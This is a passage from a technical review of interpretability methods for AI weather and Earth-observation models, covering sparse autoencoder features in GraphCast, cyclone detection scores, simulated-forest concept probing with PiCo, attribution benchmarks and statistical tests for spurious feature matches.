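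The activation of feature 1710 tracks the extent of Arctic sea ice through the year, as recorded by the US National Snow and Ice Data Center, and feature 1437 does the same for the Antarctic. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from other variables. Doing so would help it forecast, because ice insulates the air from the warmer ocean beneath. Such an inference would also be the best argument for a label-free method, since few researchers would think to probe a model for a quantity that is neither an input nor an output.

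However, MacMillan and Ouellette show only a correlation, and a feature that tracked very cold air over the sea would produce a similar one, because that air advances and retreats with the ice. GraphCast receives air temperature as an input. The agreement in timing adds little, because any two yearly cycles correlate if they are nearly in step. Two yearly sine waves one month apart still have a correlation of cos 30°, or about 0.87. A stricter test would use years with unusually little ice for the temperature and check whether the feature follows the ice or the air temperature.

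### Features locked to the mesh

Some features have nothing to do with weather. They are active at the same mesh nodes almost regardless of the state of the atmosphere, and MacMillan and Ouellette call them grid-locked. The likely cause is the way GraphCast's mesh is built up. It starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. Splitting every triangle into four, n times over, gives

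number of nodes = 10 × 4ⁿ + 2

which is 12 at the start, 42 after one round and 40,962 after six. GraphCast keeps the connections from every round. The 12 original nodes therefore have long-range connections as well as short ones, while a node from the last round has only short ones. The nodes do different work in passing information around the globe, and the SAE picks up the difference.

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, devised a test for such features using the same dictionary. They shifted all the input weather east or west by a fixed angle, such as 90°, and ran GraphCast again. A weather feature should move with the weather, whereas a grid-locked one should stay where it was. For each feature they computed

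s = corr(new activation, old activation at the same nodes) − corr(new activation, old activation shifted with the weather)

Six features had an s of at least 0.5 at all five angles they tried.

These features support the method in that they suggest the dictionary reflects how GraphCast actually works, including parts that no meteorologist would have looked for. Gu and Last found that removing one of them makes the forecasts worse, so that feature is not just an artefact of the autoencoder. But these features also weaken the case for the method, because they show that a feature can have a clear, stable pattern without representing anything physical.

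Gu and Last also used rotation to label features more strictly. For each feature, they calculated how unusual several weather variables were at the nodes where it was active, and took the most unusual one as a candidate label. They then rotated the feature's pattern to 127 other longitudes and repeated the calculation. Rotation preserves the pattern's size, shape and latitude but breaks its link to that day's weather. They accepted a label only if the association was much stronger at the true position than at the rotated ones, and if the leading variable was clearly ahead of the runner-up. On data with no real link, this procedure still labelled 2.7% of features, which would be about 110 in a dictionary of 4,096. MacMillan and Ouellette describe only about a dozen features individually, and chose most of those by looking at maps, so their results show that the dictionary contains physical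 features but not how common they are.

### One feature as a cyclone detector

MacMillan and Ouellette tested for cyclone features more rigorously. They transferred masks for 2019 to 2021, showing which parts of the globe were inside a tropical cyclone, to GraphCast's mesh. They then fitted a separate logistic probe for each feature, using only that feature's activation at a node as input.

Nodes outside cyclones outnumbered nodes inside them by 10,000 to one, so the loss was weighted to make the two groups count equally. The same kind of probe was fitted to single neurons, meaning the 512 original numbers at each node.

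The best feature, number 3243, reached an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best neuron. It is active in all the major cyclone basins and tracks individual storms such as Hurricane Ida in 2021 and Typhoon Hagibis in 2019.

An F1 of 0.48 may sound mediocre, but the rarity of cyclones makes a high score very difficult. If a detector has recall r and raises a false alarm at a fraction f of the nodes outside cyclones, and there are N such nodes for each one inside, then

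F1 = 2r / (1 + r + N f)

Consider a detector that catches 90% of cyclone nodes and raises a false alarm at only 1% of the others. Its F1 depends almost entirely on N:

| Nodes outside cyclones for each node inside (N) | F1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 |

To reach 0.48 at the real ratio, a detector can raise at most about 2.2 false alarms per cyclone node, or one for every 4,600 nodes outside cyclones, even if it misses no cyclone nodes. Feature 3243 must therefore be highly selective.

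The F1 score may understate how well the feature matches cyclones. On average, only about four of the 40,962 nodes lie inside a cyclone at any moment, so a feature in nearly the right place can lose half its score. If a storm covers four nodes and the feature is active at four, but only two are the same, F1 is 0.5. MacMillan and Ouellette also counted nodes on the edge of a mask as outside the cyclone, so some near misses count as false alarms.

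The comparison with neurons is less convincing. MacMillan and Ouellette describe the neuron's F1 of 0.01 as essentially random, but at this ratio a detector that flags every node, or flags nodes by coin flip, scores only 0.0002. A neuron that flagged 90% of cyclone nodes and 1.8% of the others would be a useful detector and still score 0.01. The weighted loss also disadvantages neurons. It fits the probe as if half of all nodes lay inside cyclones, so a 50% probability threshold is much too low for real data, where cyclone nodes are rare. Sparse features avoid most of the resulting false alarms because, unlike neurons, they are zero at most nodes.

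A linear probe on all 512 numbers would be a fairer comparison, because information about cyclones could be spread over many neurons. Such a probe might well match or beat the SAE feature, but training it would require cyclone labels, which the SAE did not need to find its feature.

Tempest, Bevlich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, applied another label-free method, principal component analysis, to a smaller version of GraphCast. This method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They fitted it to the nodes within a circle around the Sahel, where moist and dry air meet, and then mapped the first component over the whole globe. The result closely resembled the map of specific humidity, even far out over the oceans. A circle over North America gave a component that followed the large waves in the mid-latitude winds. The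 evidence consists of a few maps and no scores, but it suggests that finding a dominant variable like humidity doesn't require a sparse autoencoder.

Cyclones cover so little of the globe that they contribute almost nothing to the total variation, so a principal component fitted to the whole globe is unlikely to isolate one. A sparse dictionary can include a direction for a rare event if that direction greatly reduces the reconstruction error where the event occurs. The case for SAEs is therefore strongest for localized events like storms.

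An independent study supports the cyclone result. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained their own dictionary of the same size on layer 8. They took storm positions and wind radii from an international archive of cyclone tracks and scored every feature by comparing the nodes where it was active with the area of strong winds, without fitting a probe. Over 205 cyclones in 2018 and 2019, the best feature had a median F1 of 0.51, the highest of their five training runs. The next best feature in that dictionary reached 0.20.

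The leading feature also tends to be stronger where the pressure is lower, with a median rank correlation of 0.64 between its strength and the depth of the pressure anomaly around a storm. But how well it works varies over a storm's life. For Hurricane Dorian in 2019, it was weak and patchy while the storm was forming, reached an F1 of 0.85 near the peak, and faded before the cyclone ended. It may represent mature, well-organized cyclones rather than everything forecasters would count as a cyclone.

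### Atmospheric rivers and blocking

The results are weaker for the two other phenomena covered by the masks that MacMillan and Ouellette used. One is atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of air that carry large amounts of water vapour, often towards a coast. Several features detect them, and feature 1820 clearly responded to one that reached the western United States in February 2019. It was strongest where vapour transport was strong, rather than wherever the air was moist. But a single neuron achieves an F1 of 0.30, close to the scores of the best features. MacMillan and Ouellette think this is because atmospheric rivers correlate strongly with water vapour. Atmospheric rivers are also much more common than cyclones, which makes a high F1 easier to reach, so the 0.30 is not directly comparable with the 0.01 for cyclones.

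A later study by Mathai and colleagues (2026) looks more closely at atmospheric rivers in GraphCast. According to Liu and colleagues, it found SAE features that track a river's intensity and persist through the network's layers. This goes beyond detection, because a yes-or-no mask cannot show whether a feature distinguishes a weak river from a strong one.

MacMillan and Ouellette found no good feature for atmospheric blocking in any of their dictionaries; the best F1 was 0.1. Blocking occurs when an area of high pressure stays in place for days and diverts the weather around it. GraphCast's input may partly explain the failure, because it consists of only two states, six hours apart, which don't show how long a high has been in place. MacMillan and Ouellette could detect the failure only because labels for blocking existed, since a label-free method gives no indication of what it has missed.

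Cyclone scores also depended on dictionary size. They were highest with 2,048 or 4,096 features and fell with larger dictionaries. This may be because a large dictionary splits one concept into several, such as Atlantic hurricanes and Pacific typhoons. A feature that identified exactly half of all cyclone nodes, with no false alarms, would have an F1 of 2 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67, even if it matched a narrower concept perfectly. Scoring features one at a time can therefore understate what the whole dictionary contains.

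### Learned activation curves

In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) argues that ordinary SAEs miss some weather phenomena because their encoders are too simple. In the standard design, a feature's activation is zero up to a threshold and then rises linearly. Weather often develops differently. A heatwave, for example, may start only when several conditions are met and then intensify quickly.

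Cheon's KAN-SAE therefore learns a separate activation curve for each feature. It first computes a weighted sum h of the network's numbers, as the usual encoder does. The activation is then

z = φ(h), with φ(h) = c₁B₁(h) + … + c₉B₉(h)

where B₁ to B₉ are fixed, smooth, bump-shaped curves called B-splines, and training adjusts the nine heights c. Depending on these heights, φ can stay flat and then shoot up, or rise and level off. The idea comes from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which learn curves of this kind in place of ordinary weights. The comparison model, which Cheon calls linear, uses φ(h) = max(0, h), a function known as ReLU. Both versions minimize the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the activations.

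Cheon tested both dictionaries on SONNY, a weather model with 20.5 million parameters and a coarse 1.5° grid. Each dictionary had 1,024 features and was trained on 3.6 million vectors of 384 numbers, taken from 500 days in 2016 and 2017.

| | KAN-SAE | Linear version |
|---|---|---|
| Live features | 975 | 566 |
| Explained variance | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| Feature pairs with a correlation stronger than 0.3 | 4.4% | 11.9% |
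| Distance from the 2019 heatwave to the best feature's peak | 2° | 51° |
| Distance from Typhoon Mangkhut to the best feature's peak | 3° | 3° |

The most interesting result concerns the European heatwave of June 2019. KAN-SAE has a feature that is active over western Europe and peaks on 27 June, the height of the heatwave. Adding the feature's direction to SONNY's activations warms the forecast there. The best-matching feature in the linear dictionary is active over the Middle East. The KAN-SAE feature's learned curve stays near zero in ordinary weather and then climbs steeply. The heatwave came with a blocking high, so the result fits MacMillan and Ouellette's failure to find a blocking feature with an ordinary SAE.

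These results are too weak to support Cheon's conclusion that nonlinear activations are essential for interpreting weather models. The linear version is a weak baseline because 44.5% of its features are dead, and there are well-known remedies for dead features. Cheon mentions TopK and gated encoders but didn't test either of them, or the extra loss term that MacMillan and Ouellette used. The linear version may have missed the heatwave because it had fewer live features, not because it was linear. To find out, researchers would have to compare KAN-SAE with a linear version that has about as many live features.

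The counts of live features also use different rules. A ReLU feature is live if it is ever active. A KAN-SAE feature is live if at least one of its nine heights is 1.4021 or more in absolute value, a cut-off Cheon chose because it separates two clusters of values. This rule depends on the shape of the curve and doesn't measure how selective the feature is. The median KAN-SAE feature was active on 51 of 53 test days, which could mean that it responds to something somewhere on the globe almost every day, or that its curve is seldom exactly zero. Cheon also infers from KAN-SAE's smaller total activation that fewer features are active at once, but a hundred activations of 0.1 have the same total as a single activation of 10.

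The title's contrast with linear superposition is misleading too. Both versions reconstruct SONNY's activations as a weighted sum of directions, so both assume that features combine linearly. KAN-SAE changes only how the weights in that sum are calculated. The linear version also reconstructs the activations slightly better with far fewer live features, and it locates the typhoon equally well. Cheon acknowledges that the study covers one layer of one model and two weather events, and that the cut-off needs a better justification. On this evidence, learned curves are promising, and the results for one heatwave suggest where they might help.

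### Smaller networks and air pollution

King and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Sparse Autoencoders to Reveal Interpretable Features in Geophysical Models*, applied SAEs to much simpler networks. They found that single neurons in these networks are often polysemantic. With an SAE, units were sensitive to a third fewer inputs on average. In a network that classifies precipitation, some features corresponded to thresholds of temperature and fall speed, which help distinguish rain from snow. In another that estimates snowfall, some features followed particle concentration and the vertical structure of radar echoes. Small networks are useful test cases because researchers can check a feature against every input.

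*AuroraScope*, by Hu, Kelp and colleagues, is at the other extreme. It is a set of 48 SAEs, one for each block of the version of Aurora that forecasts air pollution, trained on global forecasts from June 2022 to May 2023. Together they contain about 475,000 features. The SAEs explain more than 99% of the variation in the activations in the outermost blocks, but only 76% to 82% in the middle of the network. A physical variable in the unexplained part would not appear among the features. Hu and colleagues also warn that a single year may not cover rare events, and that some features may be polysemantic.

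The accompanying paper, *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026), ranks the features by how much of the variation they account for at any one location and uses the top ten for steering experiments. Neither the training nor the selection therefore uses labels. However, the ranking favours features with large effects on the activations, which may not be the ones that match a pollutant or a weather system.

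### Fires, forests and crops

In the largest test against independent records, Young and Keshav trained SAEs on yearly Tessera embeddings of the land surface, with a dictionary of 1,024 features for each region. To find fire features, they took a fire with a known date and looked for features that distinguished burned from unburned land in the year after it but not in the years before, with the difference fading later. For California's 2021 Dixie Fire, 32 features met these conditions. Their average activation separates burned from unburned pixels with an AUROC of 0.914. It also peaks in the first year after each of three other Californian fires that were not used to select the features.

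Young and Keshav then repeated the procedure for other kinds of change, including logging, storm damage, landslides and new reservoirs. Their dataset, which also includes crop fields, has 3,940 cases on six continents. They selected features on some of the cases in each category and tested them on the rest, which guards against features that matched the first events only by chance. The features dated 85% of the remaining disturbances to the expected year or pair of years. For logging in Europe the figure was 83%, compared with 30% for random sets of features from the same dictionary.

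In one area of Iowa, 91% of the pixels where one feature is active are corn, although corn covers only 45% of the area. Farmers there often alternate corn with soy. In fields that switched from corn to soy between 2020 and 2021, the share of pixels with an active corn feature fell from 82% to 5%, while the share with an active soy feature rose from 5% to 83%. Both shares hardly changed in fields that grew corn in both years. Because the features changed with the crop in the same fields, they cannot merely be identifying the location.

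The features don't distinguish between forest canopy loss caused by storms, bark beetles and logging. Young and Keshav conclude that the embeddings record changes to the surface but not what caused them.

On the same 21 wildfires in the southeastern United States, where the undergrowth recovers within a year, the same selection procedure found 15 fire features in Tessera and none in AlphaEarth. The raw embeddings show the same difference. After a fire, the contrast between burned and unburned land was typically 1.56 times its largest earlier value in Tessera and 1.09 times in AlphaEarth, barely above the usual variation. In this case at least, the SAE found fire features only where the embeddings contained a clear trace of the fires.

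## The case that a sound test needs simulated scenes with known physics

When a forest burns, it loses greenness, leaf water and canopy cover at once, and the ground warms. A feature that marks the burn could be responding to any of these changes, and images of real fires may never show which. She, Blake and colleagues (2026) argue in *PiCo* that, in real observations in general, one physical property rarely changes while the others stay fixed, so researchers who want to isolate its effect on a network have to simulate that change.

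A linear probe can score well on a property that an embedding holds no separate information about. Suppose leaf water and greenness have a correlation of 0.9 across a set of field sites, and an embedding stores greenness perfectly but nothing else. A linear probe for leaf water then reaches an R² of 0.9² = 0.81. In a simulator that sets the two properties independently, the correlation is zero, and so is the probe's R².

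Statistical adjustment is a weaker remedy. Researchers could subtract the part of leaf water that greenness predicts and probe for the rest, but in this example only 19% of the variation would remain. They could adjust only for properties measured at the same sites, and such measurements are scarce. Measuring the chlorophyll or dry matter in leaves often takes extensive field or laboratory work, whereas a simulator gives the exact value for every image.

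### Synthetic climate data with a known answer

Climate researchers had already built synthetic tests for attribution methods, which divide a single prediction among a network's inputs, usually as a heat map. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, with spatial correlations taken from real monthly data. From the 458 grid cells of each map, they computed an invented regional climate value:

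y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Here xᵢ is the temperature anomaly in cell i, and Cᵢ is a curve made of straight segments that passes through zero. Because the terms add up, cell i contributes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ), and the formula gives the correct heat map for every prediction. A network trained on 900,000 of the maps predicted y for the rest with an R² just above 0.99, so the researchers treated the formula's heat map as the correct explanation of the network.

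One popular method, the gradient, had an average correlation of almost zero with the correct map. It measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly, not how much that input contributed. In y = 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 2, the output is more sensitive to x₁, but x₂ contributes 2 of the 2.3 total. Multiplying the gradient by the input raised the average correlation to about 0.8. Another method gave all regions the same sign, so in one example the Atlantic appeared to raise y when it lowered it.

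Later benchmarks exposed other faults. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a network to predict whether circular or square frames covered more of an image. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same. Several methods now gave the frames' interiors no importance, because those pixels had become zero and these methods always assign zero importance to a zero input. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) tested nine widely used methods and also found significant limitations.

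*Finding the right XAI method* (2023) recommends that climate researchers use evaluation metrics to complement benchmark datasets. Robustness, a common metric, gives higher scores to explanations that barely change when the input changes slightly. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) object that a small change in the atmosphere can have a large effect near a tipping point, so an explanation that changes sharply may be right.

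They replaced the invented formula with the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model of convection with three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The correct sensitivities follow from these equations. For example, the derivative of dy/dt with respect to x is 28 − z, so a higher x raises dy/dt when z is below 28 and lowers it when z is above 28. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to forecast the system a short time ahead, and it reached an R² of 0.9999. Its sensitivities tended to be most wrong where its forecasts were best. In stable parts of the system, errors hardly grow, so a network can forecast well there even with the wrong sensitivities. This also weakens the earlier benchmark, which relied on a high R² to show that the network had learned the formula.

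### Simulated forests

She and colleagues applied the idea to embeddings. Their method, PiCo (Physics-Informed Concept Probing), uses detailed 3D forests made with game-engine software, four coniferous and six broadleaf. A radiative transfer model traced light through these ten scenes and produced 21,000 images like those of Sentinel-2. The researchers knew the values of seven properties, or concepts, for every image:

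| Concept | Meaning | Source of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorophyll | Green pigment per area of leaf | Set between 15 and 80 µg/cm² |
| Dry matter | Solid material per area of leaf | Set between 0.005 and 0.040 g/cm² |
| Leaf water | Water per area of leaf | Set between 0.002 and 0.035 g/cm² |
| Canopy height | Height of the trees | Scene geometry |
| Vegetation cover | Share of the ground that plants cover | Scene geometry |
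| Leaf area index | Leaf area per area of ground | Scene geometry |
| Canopy density | How densely vegetation fills the canopy | Scene geometry |

They chose 50 values for each leaf property by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into equal intervals and draws one value from each. This covers the ranges evenly and keeps the three properties largely unrelated. They also simulated three heights of the sun.

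The case for controlled variation is strongest for the leaf properties. The four canopy properties come from the geometry of the scenes, where taller stands may also be denser and leafier, as in real forests. A probe for leaf area could therefore rely partly on cover or height, which the simulator was meant to prevent.

### From a probe to a concept vector

She and colleagues tested OlmoEarth, Prithvi-EO-2.0 and DINOv3-Sat, the satellite version of DINOv3, which takes in only red, green and blue light. They ran each model on the simulated images, which gave embeddings of 768 numbers for OlmoEarth and 1,024 for the other two. For each concept, they fitted a ridge regression to the embeddings and divided its weights w by their length to get the concept vector:

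v = w / ‖w‖

To apply it to a real image, they compute how far the image's embedding x lies along v and express the result relative to the other images in the dataset:

φ = (v·x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of v·x over the real training images. The seven values of φ form a short description of the image, which She and colleagues call its concept representation.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers and the probe for leaf water has weights w = (3, 4). This vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). An image with the embedding (2, 1) projects to 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. If the projections in the training set have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, then φ = (2.0 − 1.5)/0.25 = 2. The image lies two standard deviations above the training mean in the direction of more leaf water.

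This value doesn't give the water content in grams, because She and colleagues discard the probe's original scale and constant, which would give grams for simulated images but may not hold for real ones. They assume only that the direction carries over to real images. Even that is uncertain, since a probe's weights partly serve to cancel disturbances, such as the haze in the earlier example. This probe learns to cancel the disturbances in the simulation, and real images may contain different ones.

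### A test on other canopies

She and colleagues tested whether the directions work outside the ten forests by using scenes from RAMI-V, an international comparison of radiative transfer models that Lanconelli, Gobron and Robustelli (2025) describe in *The Fifth Phase of the Radiation Transfer Model Intercomparison Exercise (RAMI-V)*. Its canopies are reconstructions of real sites. The images are still simulated, so the true values are known, but the probes were not trained on these trees or their arrangement.

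For OlmoEarth and Prithvi-EO-2.0, the projections for dry matter and leaf water had correlations of 0.67 to 0.82 with the true values, so a linear fit would explain about 45% to 67% of the variation. Both properties mainly affect shortwave infrared light, which DINOv3-Sat doesn't receive. Its correlation was about zero for dry matter and weak for leaf water.

She and her colleagues then gave the other two models only the red, green and blue bands, replacing every other band with its average value. Those models' dry-matter correlations also fell to about zero. The water correlations for these two models and DINOv3-Sat were between −0.03 and 0.18. Chlorophyll, which absorbs visible light, remained readable in all three models, with a correlation of 0.59 for DINOv3-Sat.

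These failures count in favour of the method because a sound probe shouldn't recover a property that leaves almost no trace in the input. This is hard to check with real images. In Mocharla and Patel's study, visible features of the landscape probably let DINOv3-Sat's embeddings predict the weather. In the simulation, dry matter varies separately from the visible landscape, and the probe fails to predict it.

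The four canopy properties had correlations of 0.52 to 0.97 across all the models, including the restricted ones. This evidence is weaker than the number of images suggests. Each RAMI-V scene has 50 images with different leaves but the same canopy, so there are only as many independent canopies as scenes. All three models still place the sparse African savanna below the forests in canopy density. DINOv3-Sat's density readings vary more within a scene, which suggests that its density direction also responds to the leaves.

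### A prediction for Australian ground cover

She and colleagues used these results to predict how the models would perform on real images. Dry vegetation has lost its chlorophyll but still contains dry matter such as cellulose, while bare soil and rock contain neither. A model insensitive to dry matter should therefore do poorly at telling dry vegetation from bare ground, but still recognize green vegetation by its chlorophyll.

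They tested this on 1,472 field measurements from 1,390 sites across Australia. Survey teams had recorded the shares of green vegetation, dry vegetation and bare ground on plots of about one hectare. The researchers matched each measurement with a Sentinel-2 image taken within 15 days and fitted a ridge regression from the embedding to each share, keeping the training and test sites separate. Restricting the models to red, green and blue reduced R² by these percentages of its original value:

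| Type of cover | OlmoEarth | Prithvi-EO-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Green vegetation | 11.2% | 6.4% |
| Dry vegetation | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| Bare ground | 20.4% | 20.1% |

The losses for dry vegetation and bare ground are about two to three times those for green vegetation, as predicted. DINOv3-Sat also did worse on these two types than the unrestricted models. It makes sense that the two losses are so similar, because mistaking dry vegetation for bare ground makes both estimated shares wrong and leaves the estimated green share unchanged.

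The much smaller losses on green vegetation also help to rule out general damage to the models' embeddings as the explanation. Replacing bands with their averages gives the models unnatural inputs, which might cause such damage, but the damage should then affect green vegetation too. However, percentage losses exaggerate the contrast if a model starts with a lower score on dry vegetation, since a drop of 0.1 is 11% of an R² of 0.9 but 20% of an R² of 0.5.

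She and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously predicted performance on a specific task solely by probing an embedding for physical concepts. The prediction was correct but fairly safe, because a specialist who knew that dry matter absorbs shortwave infrared light could have made it from the list of bands, without a simulator. It would be more impressive if PiCo could predict which of two models with the same bands would do better, since the list of bands wouldn't be enough to tell.

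### Seven numbers for tree species

PiCo can also describe what separates one class of images from another. She and colleagues used a German dataset of Sentinel-2 patches, each 60 m across, and kept the 28,782 in which one label covered at least 90% of the labelled area. They classified each test patch by the labels of the most similar training patches, using either the full embedding or only the seven concept projections.

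The seven numbers retained 92.8% to 93.8% of the full embedding's accuracy in distinguishing broadleaf forest, conifers and cleared land. For tree types within the broadleaf and conifer groups, they retained 70.0% to 83.0%. If the full embedding were 80% accurate, for example, retaining 70% of that would mean 56% accuracy.

A classifier could reach some of that accuracy by always answering "pine", which would be right for 564 of the 1,313 conifer patches in the test set (43%). Seven arbitrary directions might also retain much of a large embedding's information. To show that the physical meaning of the directions matters, researchers would have to compare them with seven random ones, as a frozen-decoder baseline does for a sparse autoencoder.

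To measure how much each concept affects a classification, She and colleagues used Shapley values, which come from game theory. For concept k and the probability p of a class, the value is

ψₖ = Σ [|S|! (6 − |S|)! / 7!] × [p(S and k) − p(S)]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other six concepts, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. To compute p(S), the researchers keep the image's own values for the concepts in S, replace the others with values from training images, and average the classifier's output. Seven concepts have only 2⁷ = 128 subsets, so the researchers could evaluate all of them.

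Suppose the probability of "cleared land" is 0.2 when the classifier has neither concept, 0.6 with leaf area alone, 0.5 with vegetation cover alone and 0.7 with both. Leaf area adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. Vegetation cover adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its value is 0.2. The two values add up to 0.5, which is the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.7.

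She and colleagues average the absolute values over the test images and scale them to add up to 1 for each class, so an average concept scores 1/7, or about 0.14. The scores describe the classifier built on the seven projections and may not apply to one that uses the full embedding. The replacement step can also create impossible forests, such as one with almost no vegetation cover but a large leaf area. Higgs and colleagues warn that Shapley values can mislead when they rely on such combinations.

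The average projections mostly look reasonable:

| Class | Concept | OlmoEarth | Prithvi-EO-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land | Leaf area index | −1.36 | −1.29 |
| Cleared land | Vegetation cover | −0.97 | −1.44 |
| Cleared land | Chlorophyll | −0.42 | −1.48 |
| Oak | Leaf water | +0.28 | +0.03 |
| Beech | Leaf water | −0.48 | −0.05 |

Both models give cleared land low values for leaf area and vegetation cover, as expected. But the most important concept for identifying cleared land is leaf area in OlmoEarth (0.35) and chlorophyll in Prithvi-EO-2.0 (0.28). The chlorophyll result is hard to take literally, because the simulated quantity is the pigment in each square centimetre of tree leaf, and cleared land has no trees. The chlorophyll direction may instead reflect how green the whole patch looks.

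The contrast between oak and beech is harder to judge. She and her colleagues looked at leaf water because the two species use and release water differently. That difference doesn't establish that oak leaves contain more water, and the dataset has no leaf measurements to check this against.

### Why dense spruce looks sparse

The leaf-area projections fail most clearly for spruce. Field studies commonly find a higher leaf area index in spruce stands than in pine stands, yet spruce has the lowest projection of all the conifers in both models, at −0.94 for OlmoEarth and −0.29 for Prithvi-EO-2.0. Taken literally, these projections would mean that spruce has sparse foliage.

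The likely cause is near-infrared light. Leaves absorb little of it, so in the simulated forests more leaves scatter more light back to the satellite, and the leaf-area direction captures this relationship. But real spruce patches reflect only 17.9% of near-infrared light on average, compared with 23.3% for pine and 23.5% to 24.7% for the other conifers. Earlier field research found that dense spruce crowns shade themselves, which can outweigh the extra scattering from their leaves. The probe associates a darker canopy with fewer leaves, but spruce may be dark because its foliage is so dense.

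She and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, since nobody measured leaf area on these patches. The simulator's physics may still be right. A model that traces light through 3D trees can reproduce shadows, so the ten forests may have contained too few trees with spruce-like crowns. Simulating dense spruce stands with different leaf areas would show whether more leaves make them darker.

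The importance scores don't reveal the problem. In OlmoEarth, leaf area is among the most important concepts for identifying spruce (0.27) and pine (0.28). A classifier can use the direction to identify spruce because spruce does look different, even if "leaf area" is the wrong name for that difference.

### The gap between simulated and real scenes

Simulated forests are simpler than real ones in other ways. She and her colleagues set the brown pigment in leaves to zero and never let chlorophyll fall below 15 µg/cm², so the simulation contains no dead, brown leaves. They still used its results to make a prediction about dry vegetation. They also simulated images from single dates, without the seasonal changes that help distinguish many trees.

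The choice of simulator may also matter. In an earlier round of the exercise that produced the RAMI-V scenes, twelve modelling groups simulated the same realistic canopies, and their results varied much more than they did for simple, abstract scenes. A concept vector could therefore pick up peculiarities of one radiative transfer model. Testing it on images from another model would be a useful check.

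The Australian field test partly closes the gap because it uses real images and independent measurements. It shows that sensitivities found in simulated forests can help predict how a model performs on real land, even in landscapes that look quite different. But its regressions use the full embeddings, not the concept projections, so the prediction could have succeeded even if a direction that tracked dry matter in the simulation tracked something else in real images.

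The German test applies the concept vectors to real images but has no measured values for the seven concepts. Researchers can only compare the projections with what they expect of each class, which works for cleared land but fails for spruce. A direct test would compare the projections with measured leaf water, chlorophyll or leaf area at real sites. Because the directions are already fixed, it might need only a few dozen sites, far fewer than training a probe on field data would.

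## The sceptical case that matching a known quantity does not show learned physics

Simulated scenes can show which physical property a direction in an embedding tracks, but not what the network does with that property. A network might encode greenness or air pressure in a readable form and still make its predictions by a rule unlike any known physics. Sceptics also distrust many of the matches themselves, because a dictionary with thousands of features gives a researcher thousands of chances to find one that resembles the chosen quantity, and smoothly varying quantities are easy to match.

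*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for their number. The paper gets a similar result from a language model with random weights, where some directions correlate "significantly" with whether a film review is positive. Correcting for the number of tests removes these correlations, but it can't fix another mistake the paper describes, which is to treat a concept that can be read from a network as one that the network computes.

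*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example of a test that a description can pass without capturing any of a system's rules. Physicists often require that a simplified description of a system predict its own future values. A description that assigns zero to every state does this perfectly, and it passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. The study also examined SAE features in language models that strongly matched a concept. Removing a feature specifically harmed predictions of its concept in 45% of cases, compared with 0.5% for control features. A strong match was therefore informative, but more than half of the labels lacked support from the removal test.

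### How good a match chance can produce

Suppose a researcher compares a physical quantity with 22,528 features over 100 time steps, and none of the features is related to it. If the time steps are independent, the rank correlation for any one feature has a standard deviation of 1/√99, or about 0.10. Each feature has about a 1% chance of a correlation above 0.23, so about 225 features would exceed that value. The highest correlation would typically reach 0.39. To keep the chance of one or more false matches to 1%, the researcher would need a threshold of about 0.47.

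Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the share of false matches instead. For each feature, the method generates a decoy that has similar correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the label. A regression then predicts the label from features and decoys together. The score W is the size of a feature's weight minus the size of its decoy's weight. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it, so the clear losses indicate how many of the clear wins are luck:

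estimated false share = (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t)

The threshold t is the smallest one that keeps this share at or below 10%. Enkhbayar applied the method to the 512 most active features of a language model's SAE and kept 129 as related to the sentiment of film reviews. The method limits false discoveries, not missed ones, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious doesn't follow. The method also assumes that the examples are independent, which is reasonable for separate film reviews but not for successive states of a fluid.

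### Enstrophy in Walrus

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, ran into the search problem with Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that Polymathic AI trained on 19 kinds of simulation, from astrophysics to ordinary fluids. They trained a TopK SAE on one middle layer, with 22,528 features, 32 of them active at a time. Their simple test case was two-dimensional shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into vortices. Walrus's training data included this kind of flow.

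Their reference quantity was enstrophy. Vorticity, ω, measures how fast the fluid spins at a point, and enstrophy is the total squared vorticity:

E = ∫ |ω|² dx

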